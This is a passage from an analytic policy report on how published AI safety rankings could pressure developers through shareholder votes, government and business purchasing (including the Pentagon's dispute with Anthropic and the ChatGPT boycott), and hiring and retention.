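None of these resolutions passed. None dealt with controlling very capable AI or with the safety frameworks that SaferAI scores, so it is hard to predict how shareholders would vote on either. Support doesn't divide neatly along political lines. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the AI resolution that received the most support at Alphabet in 2026, while the United Church of Canada's pension plan made the request about the audit committee.

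Filers have relied mainly on news reports. NLPC (2025), the conservative group's case for its Microsoft resolution on data, cites articles from TIME and The Verge. The resolution on censorship, PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*, does mention a ranking. It says that "The World Economic Forum recently ranked 'misinformation and disinformation'" among the world's risks. That list ranks risks rather than companies, and the filer mentions it as an example of powerful people calling for censorship.

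Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit that ranks technology companies on privacy and free expression, has nevertheless helped investors draft resolutions directed at some of those companies.

A shareholder filing a resolution at Alphabet could use SaferAI's scores like this: "In 2025 SaferAI scored Google DeepMind's published safety framework at 20% and Anthropic's at 34%. Shareholders request a yearly report by an independent auditor on whether Alphabet kept the promises in its framework." A rival's higher score makes it harder for the board to reply that the request is impossible. The filer would first need to update the figures, since Anthropic has replaced its framework.

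### Why support has fallen

Support among Microsoft shareholders for the National Legal and Policy Center's resolutions on AI data fell from about 36% in December 2024 to 13.36% in December 2025. The two requests were worded differently, but support for social and environmental resolutions has also fallen across the American market since 2021. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, voted for 47% of them in the year to June 2021 and 4% in the year to June 2024. Vanguard, the second largest, supported none of the about 400 it considered in the 2024 US season.

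The managers say that the resolutions have got worse. According to BlackRock, many try to dictate how a company is run, ask for things the company already does, or have little bearing on its financial value. These complaints are partly fair, since anyone who has held $2,000 of stock for long enough can file. But political pressure also gave the managers reasons to vote with the board, whatever the quality of a resolution. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings to reduce coal production.

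Average support also exaggerates the decline, because conservative groups now file many resolutions that hardly anyone votes for. Microsoft's six shareholder resolutions in 2025 averaged 12.9% support. Without the two about censorship, which each got less than 1%, the average was 19.0%.

The two main proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, influence many votes by selling recommendations to funds that cannot study thousands of resolutions a year. JLens, a Jewish investor group that opposed the human rights resolution at Microsoft, complained that the resolution had the support of a major proxy adviser and of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The resolution got 26.34% of the vote, about twice as much as the one on data. A ranker should therefore send its evidence to the advisers as soon as a resolution is on the ballot. From 2027, Glass Lewis plans to stop giving all its clients the same standard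 recommendation, so the ranker will also have to approach more funds separately.

### How founders' votes hide outside support

A low total at a company that its founders control may conceal a lot of support among other shareholders. Suppose that insiders cast a share k of the votes and all oppose a resolution. Every vote in favour then comes from the remaining 1 − k, so:

**support among outsiders = total support ÷ (1 − k)**

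The resolution on AI data at Alphabet's 2026 meeting got 12.21% support. The company's proxy statement (Alphabet, 2026) limited voting to those who held shares on 6 April. On that date the Class B shares, mostly owned by insiders, carried 8.36 billion votes. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on the resolution, including abstentions. If every Class B share voted against it, k was 67.6% and outside support was 12.21% ÷ 0.324, or 37.6%.

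The Class B shares carry 58.9% of all Alphabet's votes, but insiders have a larger share of the votes cast because they are assumed to cast all their votes, while many outsiders don't. Using 58.9% for k would therefore give 29.7%, which is too low.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls this method conservative, but it gives the highest plausible figure for outside support. Any Class B holder who abstained, stayed away or voted in favour would lower it. If only Page and Brin are counted as insiders, k is 60.4% and support among everyone else is about 31%. A filer should quote the range, 31% to 38%. Even the lower figure is more than double the 13.36% that the same group's resolution got at Microsoft, where no founder has control. Many of the same funds hold shares in both companies, so the difference may come from the wording or the advisers' recommendations.

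Founder control also makes the resubmission thresholds much harder to reach, because they apply to the total vote. With k at 67.6%, a resolution at Alphabet needs about 15% of the outside vote to reach 5% of the total, 46% to reach 15%, and 77% to reach 25%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says that the resolution on AI data can return in 2027, but the text of the rule does not guarantee this. Shareholders have voted on the resolution twice, so it needed 15% of the total vote. It fell short with about a third of the outside vote, so Alphabet may exclude it.

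### Whether boards act on a losing vote

Companies can feel pressure to take advisory resolutions seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*). The direct cost of a resolution is too small to explain that pressure. According to McRitchie, the SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies about $49,000 per resolution, a tenth of the cost of the whistleblowing policy in the earlier example. The pressure must come mainly from embarrassment, or from directors' fear that dissatisfied shareholders will vote against them next.

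The best statistical evidence concerns corporate governance. McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who compared governance resolutions that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. Passing one was associated with an abnormal return of 1.3%, and each adopted change added about 2.8% to the company's value. McRitchie also mentions that proxy access, the right of large shareholders to nominate directors on the company's own ballot, spread from six companies to about 800.

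These results show that resolutions can change companies, but they don't apply well to AI. The research compares votes close to 50%, and no AI resolution in the table came close to that. The reforms were also fairly cheap changes to how boards are elected and run, much like those that followed MSCI's downgrades.

Alphabet provides the clearest example of a board ignoring its shareholders. A resolution to give every share one vote got about 31% in 2023, according to Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), then 30.63% in 2025 and 31.10% in 2026. Outside support may have been as high as 96% in 2026. Page and Brin would lose control of the company if they agreed, which would be far worse for them than any embarrassment.

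When a company has acted on AI, the change usually cannot be credited to the resolution alone. Alphabet set up its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing a resolution asking it to write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the one case in which a resolution changed the company. But filers had until about the end of 2025 to submit resolutions for that meeting, so Alphabet may have created the committee before it received this one. Earlier resolutions and letters about AI could still have contributed.

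At Microsoft, too, the timing makes it hard to credit the shareholder vote with the company's review. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement by supporters of the human rights resolution, describes how Microsoft's first review missed the Israeli military's misuse of its technology. Press reports then prompted a second review, which found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. That review began before the vote, in which the resolution won 26.34% support. Microsoft published a summary six months after the vote, in June 2026, but the investors say it leaves out the method and the specific findings, so the vote didn't get them the report they wanted either.

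They have filed again, and shareholders will vote on the new resolution on 8 December 2026. It has 56 filers with more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, compared with 60 filers and $80 million for the 2025 resolution. Filing repeatedly may matter more than any single result, because a board that expects the same request every year has more reason to settle it. That helps only if the resolution keeps winning enough votes to meet the resubmission thresholds, which is much easier at Microsoft than at Alphabet.

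Shareholders can also vote against the directors who refused a request. Hunter expects some filers to turn to such campaigns now that the SEC's staff have withdrawn. These campaigns would remain possible if Rule 14a-8 disappeared. John Hennessy, who chairs the committee responsible for Alphabet's governance, was re-elected in 2026 with 85.01% of the vote. If all the Class B shares supported him, he received only 53.8% of the outside vote. Opposition to Alphabet's directors mostly tracked their length of service, and there is no sign that AI caused it. But a ranker could give funds a reason to oppose a particular director, such as the chair of the committee that oversees AI at a company with a poor grade.

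## Getting a ranking into purchasing decisions

Customers can reduce a company's revenue directly by leaving, which shareholders can't do by selling their shares or voting. Many customers also have to compare suppliers and justify their choice, so a published comparison is useful to them.

Governments buy under published rules and often hold a tender, a formal competition in which suppliers submit bids. Companies write their own purchasing rules and usually send a new supplier a long questionnaire before signing a contract. Consumers subscribe or cancel without any formal process.

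### Three ways to use a grade

A government or company can use a ranking by requiring a minimum grade, awarding points for the grade in a tender, or asking about it in a supplier review.

A minimum grade is the easiest requirement to apply, but the buyer has to choose it carefully. Under the July 2026 AI Safety Index, a minimum of C would admit Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A minimum of C+ would admit only Anthropic, so there would be no competition on price, and a minimum of B- would exclude every developer.

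Awarding points for safety lets every company stay in the bidding. Suppose a tender gives 50 points for quality, 40 for price and 10 for safety. The lowest bidder gets all 40 price points, and the others get proportionally fewer. Safety points are scaled from each company's index score, which is out of 4.3, so Anthropic would get 6.2, OpenAI 5.3 and xAI 1.5. If all three were equal on quality and Anthropic bid $100 million, xAI would have to bid below about $88 million to beat it, but OpenAI could win with anything below about $97.8 million. The points would therefore put xAI at a large disadvantage but hardly affect competition between Anthropic and OpenAI.

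A question in a supplier review is the weakest of the three, because a supplier that answers badly may still win the sale. It is also the easiest to get buyers to adopt, since they don't have to defend excluding anyone.

### Ratings that governments have used

EPEAT, a register of greener electronics launched in 2006, shows how buyers can influence manufacturers by requiring a minimum grade. It rates products bronze if they meet all the required criteria, silver if they also meet half of the optional ones, and gold if they meet three quarters. In January 2007 President George W. Bush ordered federal agencies to choose registered products (bronze or above) for at least 95% of their purchases in the categories EPEAT covered, which gave manufacturers who wanted federal business a strong reason to register.

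In 2012 Apple withdrew its products from EPEAT. Officials in San Francisco, whose rules required EPEAT certification for the city's computers, said they would stop buying Macs. Within days Apple's head of hardware, Bob Mansfield, called the withdrawal a mistake and put the products back. San Francisco was a tiny customer, but federal agencies and many universities had similar rules, so Apple could have lost their business too. Returning was also easy, because the products already qualified. Environmental groups then complained that one new laptop was too hard to repair to deserve its gold rating, but EPEAT kept it on the register after a review. Such a register also needs big manufacturers to take part, which makes it awkward to fail their products.

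EPEAT had two advantages over a scorecard of AI developers. It rated the product the agency was buying, and an official could look up the rating on the day of purchase. The AI Safety Index grades whole companies, and developers may release several models between editions. Political support can also disappear, as it did in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the latest executive order on sustainable federal purchasing.

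In 2009 ProRail, which manages the Dutch railway network, introduced the CO2 Performance Ladder, a scheme that rewards companies for measuring and cutting their emissions. Companies earned a level from 1 to 5, and when comparing bids, ProRail took up to 10% off the price offered by those at the top. It would treat a €10 million bid from such a company as €9 million, but still pay the full €10 million. A contractor could therefore compare what each level was worth with the cost of reaching it, which is the calculation behind the leverage condition.

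The campaign against apartheid produced a ranking much closer to a responsibility scorecard. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, drew up principles for American companies in South Africa, such as equal pay and desegregated workplaces. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded the companies that signed, largely from their own reports. Universities and pension funds used the grades mainly to decide which shares to hold. A 1982 Connecticut law, for example, required companies in the state's funds to have one of the better grades.

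Cities also used their purchasing power, but many of their laws applied to any supplier that did business in South Africa, so a company with the best grade under the Sullivan principles could still lose a contract. Sullivan himself abandoned the principles in 1987 and called on companies to leave the country. A ranking that rewards the best companies is of little use to a buyer who thinks all of them should stop, and some critics of AI developers take that view.

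Federal law can also limit how American states and cities choose suppliers. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law that added 10% to bids from companies doing business in Burma. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2000, in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*, because it conflicted with sanctions Congress had passed. A state that penalised AI developers over safety could face a similar challenge if Congress legislated on the same subject.

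### What corporate customers get from their suppliers

Dai, Liang and Ng (*Socially Responsible Corporate Customers*, 2021) studied corporate customers and their suppliers in many countries. They found that responsible conduct spreads from customers to suppliers but not the other way. To test whether the customers were the cause, they looked at events that changed a customer's conduct for reasons unrelated to its suppliers, such as product scandals and shareholder resolutions that narrowly passed. They also found that responsible customers choose responsible suppliers, which explains part of the similarity between them.

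These results may not carry over to AI, because the typical customer in such studies is a big company that buys from a smaller supplier and can replace it. Anthropic, by contrast, is worth more than nearly all of its customers.

A supplier that won't change its conduct may still answer questions. In *Engaging Supply Chains in Climate Change* (2013), Jira and Toffel studied companies that had asked thousands of suppliers in 49 countries for information about their emissions and climate risks. Suppliers were more likely to answer, and gave fuller answers, when more of their customers asked and when those customers seemed committed to using the information. The study shows an association, not a proven effect, but a ranker can help create both conditions by giving many buyers the same question and asking them to say how they will use the reply.

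EcoVadis, a French rating company, has rated more than 100,000 suppliers on environmental and social conduct, and large companies use the scores to decide which suppliers to keep or to press for improvement. A supplier can show one score to all its customers instead of filling in dozens of questionnaires. AI developers that now answer similar questions from thousands of business customers might welcome a safety score for the same reason.

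### What business buyers ask AI developers for

No government or large company appears to name the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's scores or any similar ranking in its purchasing rules. Some trade articles advise buyers to consult the index, but this doesn't show that buyers do.

The available surveys suggest that buyers have other priorities. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed chief information officers in 15 industries for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* and found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability in choosing a model. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and found that performance was the main reason companies changed models, ahead of price. Both samples are small, and both firms profit when companies spend more on AI.

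Cost has since become more pressing. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain found that 40% had AI cost savings below 10%. A purchasing department already struggling to justify its AI bill is unlikely to pay more for a more responsible supplier.

Buyers ask about some kinds of safety. They commonly require a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses how a company protects data, or a certificate under ISO 27001, the international standard for information security. They also want a promise that the developer won't train its models on their data. A newer standard, ISO 42001, covers the management of AI, and Anthropic obtained a certificate under it in January 2025. This certificate confirms that a company has processes for managing AI risks, but it doesn't certify that the company's models are safe.

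These requirements give a ranker a place to start. Many American universities assess suppliers with a shared questionnaire, the HECVAT, which has included questions about AI since 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance has also published a questionnaire for AI suppliers. If either questionnaire included a question about whether an outside auditor had checked the developer's compliance with its own safety framework, hundreds of buyers could start asking it at once. A developer would find that harder to ignore than a letter from one university.

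### The conditions governments set when they buy AI

US federal purchasing rules cover data, competition and political neutrality more than safety. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, told them to stop suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid depending on a single supplier. In December 2025 it told agencies to require that language models be truthful and politically neutral. Suppliers must also provide an acceptable use policy and documents such as a model card, which describes a model and its test results. Agencies therefore collect some of the evidence that raters use, but they don't have to consider the raters' grades.

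A low price can outweigh a bad reputation. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates for other federal agencies, made a deal that gave each agency access to xAI's Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. At the time, xAI had a D in the AI Safety Index, and Public Citizen and other groups had already urged the government to keep Grok out of federal offices because of its antisemitic answers.

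States have more freedom than this suggests. California requires bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they sell and to complete a factsheet that state staff use to assess its risk. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025 because of its links to China, which shows that a state can exclude a developer quickly. In December 2025, President Trump asked for a federal law that would override many state AI laws but exempt the states' own purchasing, so a ranker may find it easier to change what a state buys than what it regulates.

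European public buyers work under stricter procurement law. The EU's 2014 procurement directive lets them require a label or award points for social and environmental qualities, but the criteria must relate to what they are buying. According to its preamble, they may not require bidders to have a general social or environmental responsibility policy. An overall grade that covers a company's lobbying or its plans for superintelligence would probably not be allowed as a criterion. Safety test results for the model being bought would be much easier to defend. The Dutch emissions ladder fits the rules because a company must apply its commitments to the project it is bidding for.

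In 2012 the EU's top court ruled on a tender for coffee machines in which the Dutch province of North Holland had specified two sustainability labels, Max Havelaar and EKO. The court held that the province should have listed the underlying criteria and accepted other proof that a product met them. A ranking organization that wants European governments to use its work should therefore publish criteria that buyers can copy into a tender, as well as grades. The European Commission also offers public bodies voluntary model contract clauses for buying AI.

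### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US defence department tried much harder than any other known customer to change an AI developer's policy. It wanted fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology, drawn from a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

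President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could no longer deal with Anthropic at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that this ban could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which supply the military and had invested billions in Anthropic. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted there, thought the action legally very weak. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its own staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

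Anthropic sued over designations under two different laws and has so far won one case and lost the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for the company's views. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier, but not that it could impose such broad penalties (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors.

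The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to worry that a restricted model might shut down during a military operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law covers suppliers who might sabotage a product, not a contractor who openly enforces its terms. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

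For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but contractors can use Claude in their other work.

The cost to Anthropic is hard to measure. OpenAI took over a deal worth up to $200 million, or about a quarter of one percent of Anthropic's yearly sales at their October rate. The indirect losses may be much larger. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) predicted in March that a lasting blacklist would cost tens of billions over the following years. Anthropic has an interest in a high figure because it is asking courts to recognise the harm. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the dispute could make customers delay purchases or demand extra protection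 in their contracts.

Anthropic kept both restrictions. It may have valued them more than the lost business, or expected the courts to limit the damage. Either way, a ranker can't assume that losing a big contract will change a developer's policy on something its leaders care about.

Other developers may also have to choose between a better grade and defence contracts. A rater that grades military contracts, as the Future of Life Institute does, would probably credit Anthropic's restrictions, but the largest buyer in the United States punished Anthropic for them. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. In Europe, a developer facing the same choice would have to rely on its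 contract, because the EU's AI Act doesn't cover purely military systems.

### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

Consumers reacted in the opposite way. A campaign called QuitGPT had been asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions since early February, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a political donation and US immigration authorities were using the company's technology. OpenAI's Pentagon deal on 28 February brought the campaign far more attention. The organisers soon claimed more than a million participants, but they counted people who had shared a message or signed up on the website as well as those who had cancelled.

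App data give a better measure. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower for the United States:

| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalls, 28 February | Up 295% on the day before | Not given |
| Downloads, 28 February | Down 13% on the day before | Up 51% on the day before |
| Daily users, 28 February | Down 13% on the day before | Up 5% on the day before |
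| Daily users, compared with the previous week | Down 2% | Not given |
| App Store rank, 28 February | Fell one place to second | Rose to first |

The 2% is a better measure of the effect on OpenAI's business than the 295% that made headlines. 28 February was a Saturday, and people use ChatGPT less at weekends, so much of the one-day fall in users would have happened anyway. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If Claude's audience had doubled and every new user had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its users.

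Only part of Claude's rise in the App Store came from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It ranked 124th on 28 January and had climbed about a hundred places by 22 February, before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Between those dates, Anthropic released a new model and advertised during the Super Bowl.

Sensor Tower's published figures end on 3 March, so they don't show how many people came back. By June, ChatGPT's market share had fallen below 50% for the first time, but it had more than a billion monthly users, and the rival gaining ground was Google's Gemini (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Google also had a Pentagon contract, so a boycott over military work probably doesn't explain Gemini's gains.

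Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) offer a more likely explanation in *Competition in Generative AI*. They studied card payments by American consumers up to April 2026 and found that people switch more often when a company releases a major new model. Only 2.9% of consumers paid for any of the main AI services, and nearly all of those paid $30 a month or less. Between 20% and 45% of a provider's subscribers were still paying after a year. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the card records don't show why anyone left. Some of the departures in March could therefore have been protests.

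A cancellation costs the company less than a full year's subscription because many subscribers would have left during the year anyway. A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan who stayed all year would pay $240. If subscribers leave at a steady rate and 45% remain after a year, the average subscriber pays about $171 over that year. If only 20% remain, the average is about $127. A million extra cancellations would cost OpenAI between $127 million and $171 million in revenue. Avoiding that loss would easily justify a whistleblowing policy, but not a delay that cost $300 million. People who delete a free account cost the company even less, mainly in lost advertising revenue.

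Within days of the deal, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed it and said it would add wording against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Customers were not the only source of pressure, since OpenAI's own staff and the press were also objecting. Adding wording was also a smaller concession than cancelling the contract, which OpenAI kept.

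### What shoppers pay for ethical labels

The boycott followed a single, very public event. Experiments with ethical labels in shops better indicate how a grade might affect purchases in an ordinary month.

Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira put Fair Trade labels on two popular coffees in 26 American grocery stores and compared them with the same coffees with an uninformative label. They report in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015) that the Fair Trade label raised sales by almost 10%. When they also raised prices, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady after an 8% price increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase.

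Two other experiments fit this pattern. Hainmueller and Hiscox labelled clothes in Banana Republic's outlet stores with information about factory conditions. Sales of a more expensive women's item rose by about 14%, but sales of a cheaper one didn't rise. Hiscox and Smyth found that sales of towels and candles labelled as made under good working conditions rose at an upmarket home furnishings store in New York, even after price increases of 10% to 20%. That store's customers are probably richer than most, so this result is closer to an upper limit than to a typical one.

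The main basic AI subscriptions cost about the same, so a shopper could choose the better-graded company without paying more, as with the coffee whose price did not change. But Egan and colleagues found that consumers are highly sensitive to price, so they might leave if a rival offered a discount.

The experiments also depended on showing people the label as they chose. People don't see the AI Safety Index when they download an app. A ranker would need Apple or Google to show grades in its app store, which for Google would mean displaying its own C. Comparison websites and magazines that review chatbots are more realistic partners.

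### How easily business customers can leave

Consumers can switch chatbots in minutes, and Anthropic has made this easier by letting people import what another chatbot remembers about them. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, suggests that integration with other products may determine which companies keep their subscribers.

Integration already makes it harder for businesses to leave an AI supplier. Technology chiefs surveyed by Andreessen Horowitz said that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had made switching harder because staff had spent a long time tuning instructions for one model. In Menlo's survey, only 11% of companies had changed their model supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's existing business customers spend about 40% more each year, even after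 subtracting those that leave. If a bad grade drove some customers away, increased spending by others would offset at least part of the loss.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude gives some idea of how long a determined customer takes to leave an AI supplier. In February an official told Axios that removing Claude would be very painful, according to Fortune (2026), and the insiders quoted by Axios thought rivals might need months to match it for military use. By September, about six months after the order to remove it, the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, its chief technology officer said. Few companies would put that much effort into changing suppliers because of a grade in a ranking.

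Buyers might act on a ranking gradually. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 37% of companies used five or more models, so they could send more work to a better-graded AI developer without ending any contract. Keeping several models available also helps buyers if they lose access to one. Constantin reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and that developers in India lost access overnight.

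The small number of suppliers limits what any of these buyers can demand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have similar grades, so a buyer that needs one of their models can't credibly threaten to leave over a grade. It can instead ask for conditions, such as a right to see outside safety audits, and the best time to do so is when a large contract is up for renewal.

Cloud platforms make it easier to switch models but can leave the developer unreviewed. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon has its contract with Amazon, which it may already have approved as a supplier, so nobody at the bank needs to review Anthropic. If the bank wants another model, it can often pick one from the same catalogue without a new contract. An engineer would probably make that choice, so a ranker who reached only the bank's purchasing department could fail to influence it.

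The best place for a grade may be the catalogue where engineers choose a model. Microsoft began to rank models by safety in its Azure catalogue in 2025, using tests of whether a model gives harmful answers or contains knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The ranking covers models rather than companies, and Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, chooses the tests. But engineers see the safety comparison while they are choosing a model. A ranker could ask Microsoft, Amazon and Google to add a column showing whether each developer has let outsiders audit its safety promises.

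## Reaching job-seekers and staff

A researcher whom several developers want to hire can change employer in weeks, while business customers may take months to change AI supplier. A poor grade could deter such researchers from applying to a developer, leaving it to hire weaker candidates or pay more to attract the same ones. It could also give current staff a reason to object, organise or resign.

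An applicant with three offers wants a ranker to show how the employers differ. Employees have already chosen an employer, so they can do more with a list of what it gets wrong and what it could change.

### Whether responsible employers can pay less

Studies of ordinary companies suggest that many people prefer a responsible employer and will accept lower pay to work for one, but almost none of these studies tested the effect of a published grade.

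Turban and Greening came closest in *Corporate Social Performance and Organizational Attractiveness to Prospective Employees* (1997), which SaferAI cites to support its claim about hiring. They took ratings of large American companies from KLD, a firm that scored companies for responsible investors, and asked business students how attractive each company was as an employer. The students tended to prefer the companies with better ratings. But the researchers hadn't shown them the ratings, so the study can't establish that publishing a rating changes anyone's mind. The students may simply have liked well-run companies that also scored well.

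Experiments give better evidence of cause. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-entry firm and advertised jobs to more than 1,100 job-seekers. They varied the pay between $11 and $15 an hour and told only some job-seekers about the firm's socially useful work. Mentioning this work raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as the higher pay did, and attracted more productive workers who made fewer mistakes.

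In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Burbano ran experiments on two online freelancing sites. On the first, people who learned of the employer's social responsibility asked for 44% less to do the same job. On the second, the best performers were willing to give up the most pay. The discount would probably be far smaller for a permanent job, because a freelancer who bids low on one small task gives up very little.

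In *Polarizing Corporations* (2023), Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues worked with Brazil's largest job platform to vary what job-seekers read about companies' environmental, social and governance practices. On average, job-seekers preferred companies with better practices. The preference was strongest among highly educated and politically liberal people, which is mildly encouraging for efforts to reach AI researchers.

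Each of these experiments tested a favourable message, whereas a safety ranking contains mostly bad news and comes from an outsider the applicant may never have heard of.

In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu used Swedish employment records to find that people in more environmentally sustainable sectors earned roughly a tenth less than similar people elsewhere. The gap was larger among highly skilled workers. They classified employers by sector, so the result doesn't depend on workers having seen a rating. Jobs in those sectors may also differ in ways the records don't show, such as shorter hours or more security.

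### What developers pay to keep researchers

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *The New York Times* reported soon afterwards that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. Very few people get such offers, but average pay is also high. In December 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's stock awards at about $1.5 million per employee. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic spends an average of more than $100,000 a month on each employee, or more than $1.2 million a year. That average includes lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers.

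SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, compared retention in its *State of Talent Report* (2025):

| Company | Recruits still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI, and for Google DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Among these three companies and Meta, Anthropic also ranks first in the AI Safety Index and Meta last. With only four companies, a match between staff moves and safety rankings could easily be a coincidence, and Anthropic was growing fast, which attracts people whatever they think about safety.

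Enough money can also draw staff to a company with a worse grade. In the summer of 2025 several researchers left OpenAI for Meta, when the AI Safety Index gave OpenAI a C and Meta a D. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers and had lost fewer people to Meta than other companies had. If he's right, a reputation for responsibility may already save Anthropic a good deal in pay, though its staff may also have stayed because they owned shares that were rising quickly.

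Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 filing that it might fail to retain key staff (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Most technology companies give the same warning. More unusually, Anthropic acknowledged that even "within our organization" there is concern that AI could endanger humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Employees with that concern are more likely to care about a bad safety grade, so Anthropic probably has more to lose from one than a developer whose staff rarely think about the subject.

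Anthropic's listing has made it easier for its staff to afford to leave. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, expected it to make many of them millionaires. Many shareholders face limits on selling for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027. The Future of Life Institute has published its index in July or December, so a July 2027 edition would reach Anthropic's staff soon after many of them could sell. Those still waiting to receive promised shares would have a reason to stay.

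### Whether candidates look at safety grades

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether they consulted a safety ranking before taking a job. There is better evidence that some consider a developer's general reputation for safety. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic early in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

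Both had worked at OpenAI, so neither needed a ranking to form an opinion of it. Senior researchers usually have friends at the other developers and can ask them what happens when a safety test threatens to delay a launch. They learn little from a grade based on public documents. The grade could be more useful to job-seekers without such friends, such as a new graduate or a security engineer leaving a bank.

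These people often look for work through job boards. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice to people who want to do good, runs a board that many people interested in AI safety use. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued that the board should stop listing jobs at OpenAI. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety and had already limited its listings to information security and direct safety work. He kept those listings because he thought that listing a job didn't endorse the employer and that people could still do useful work there.

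Barnes had acted on news stories about OpenAI, not on a ranking. His answer shows that a job board might want a ranker to judge particular jobs. A finding about whether the security team can delay a launch would help him decide whether to list a job protecting OpenAI's models from theft, but an overall grade of C doesn't. General recruitment sites such as LinkedIn reach far more people, but they have less reason to publish information that annoys the companies that pay to advertise on them.

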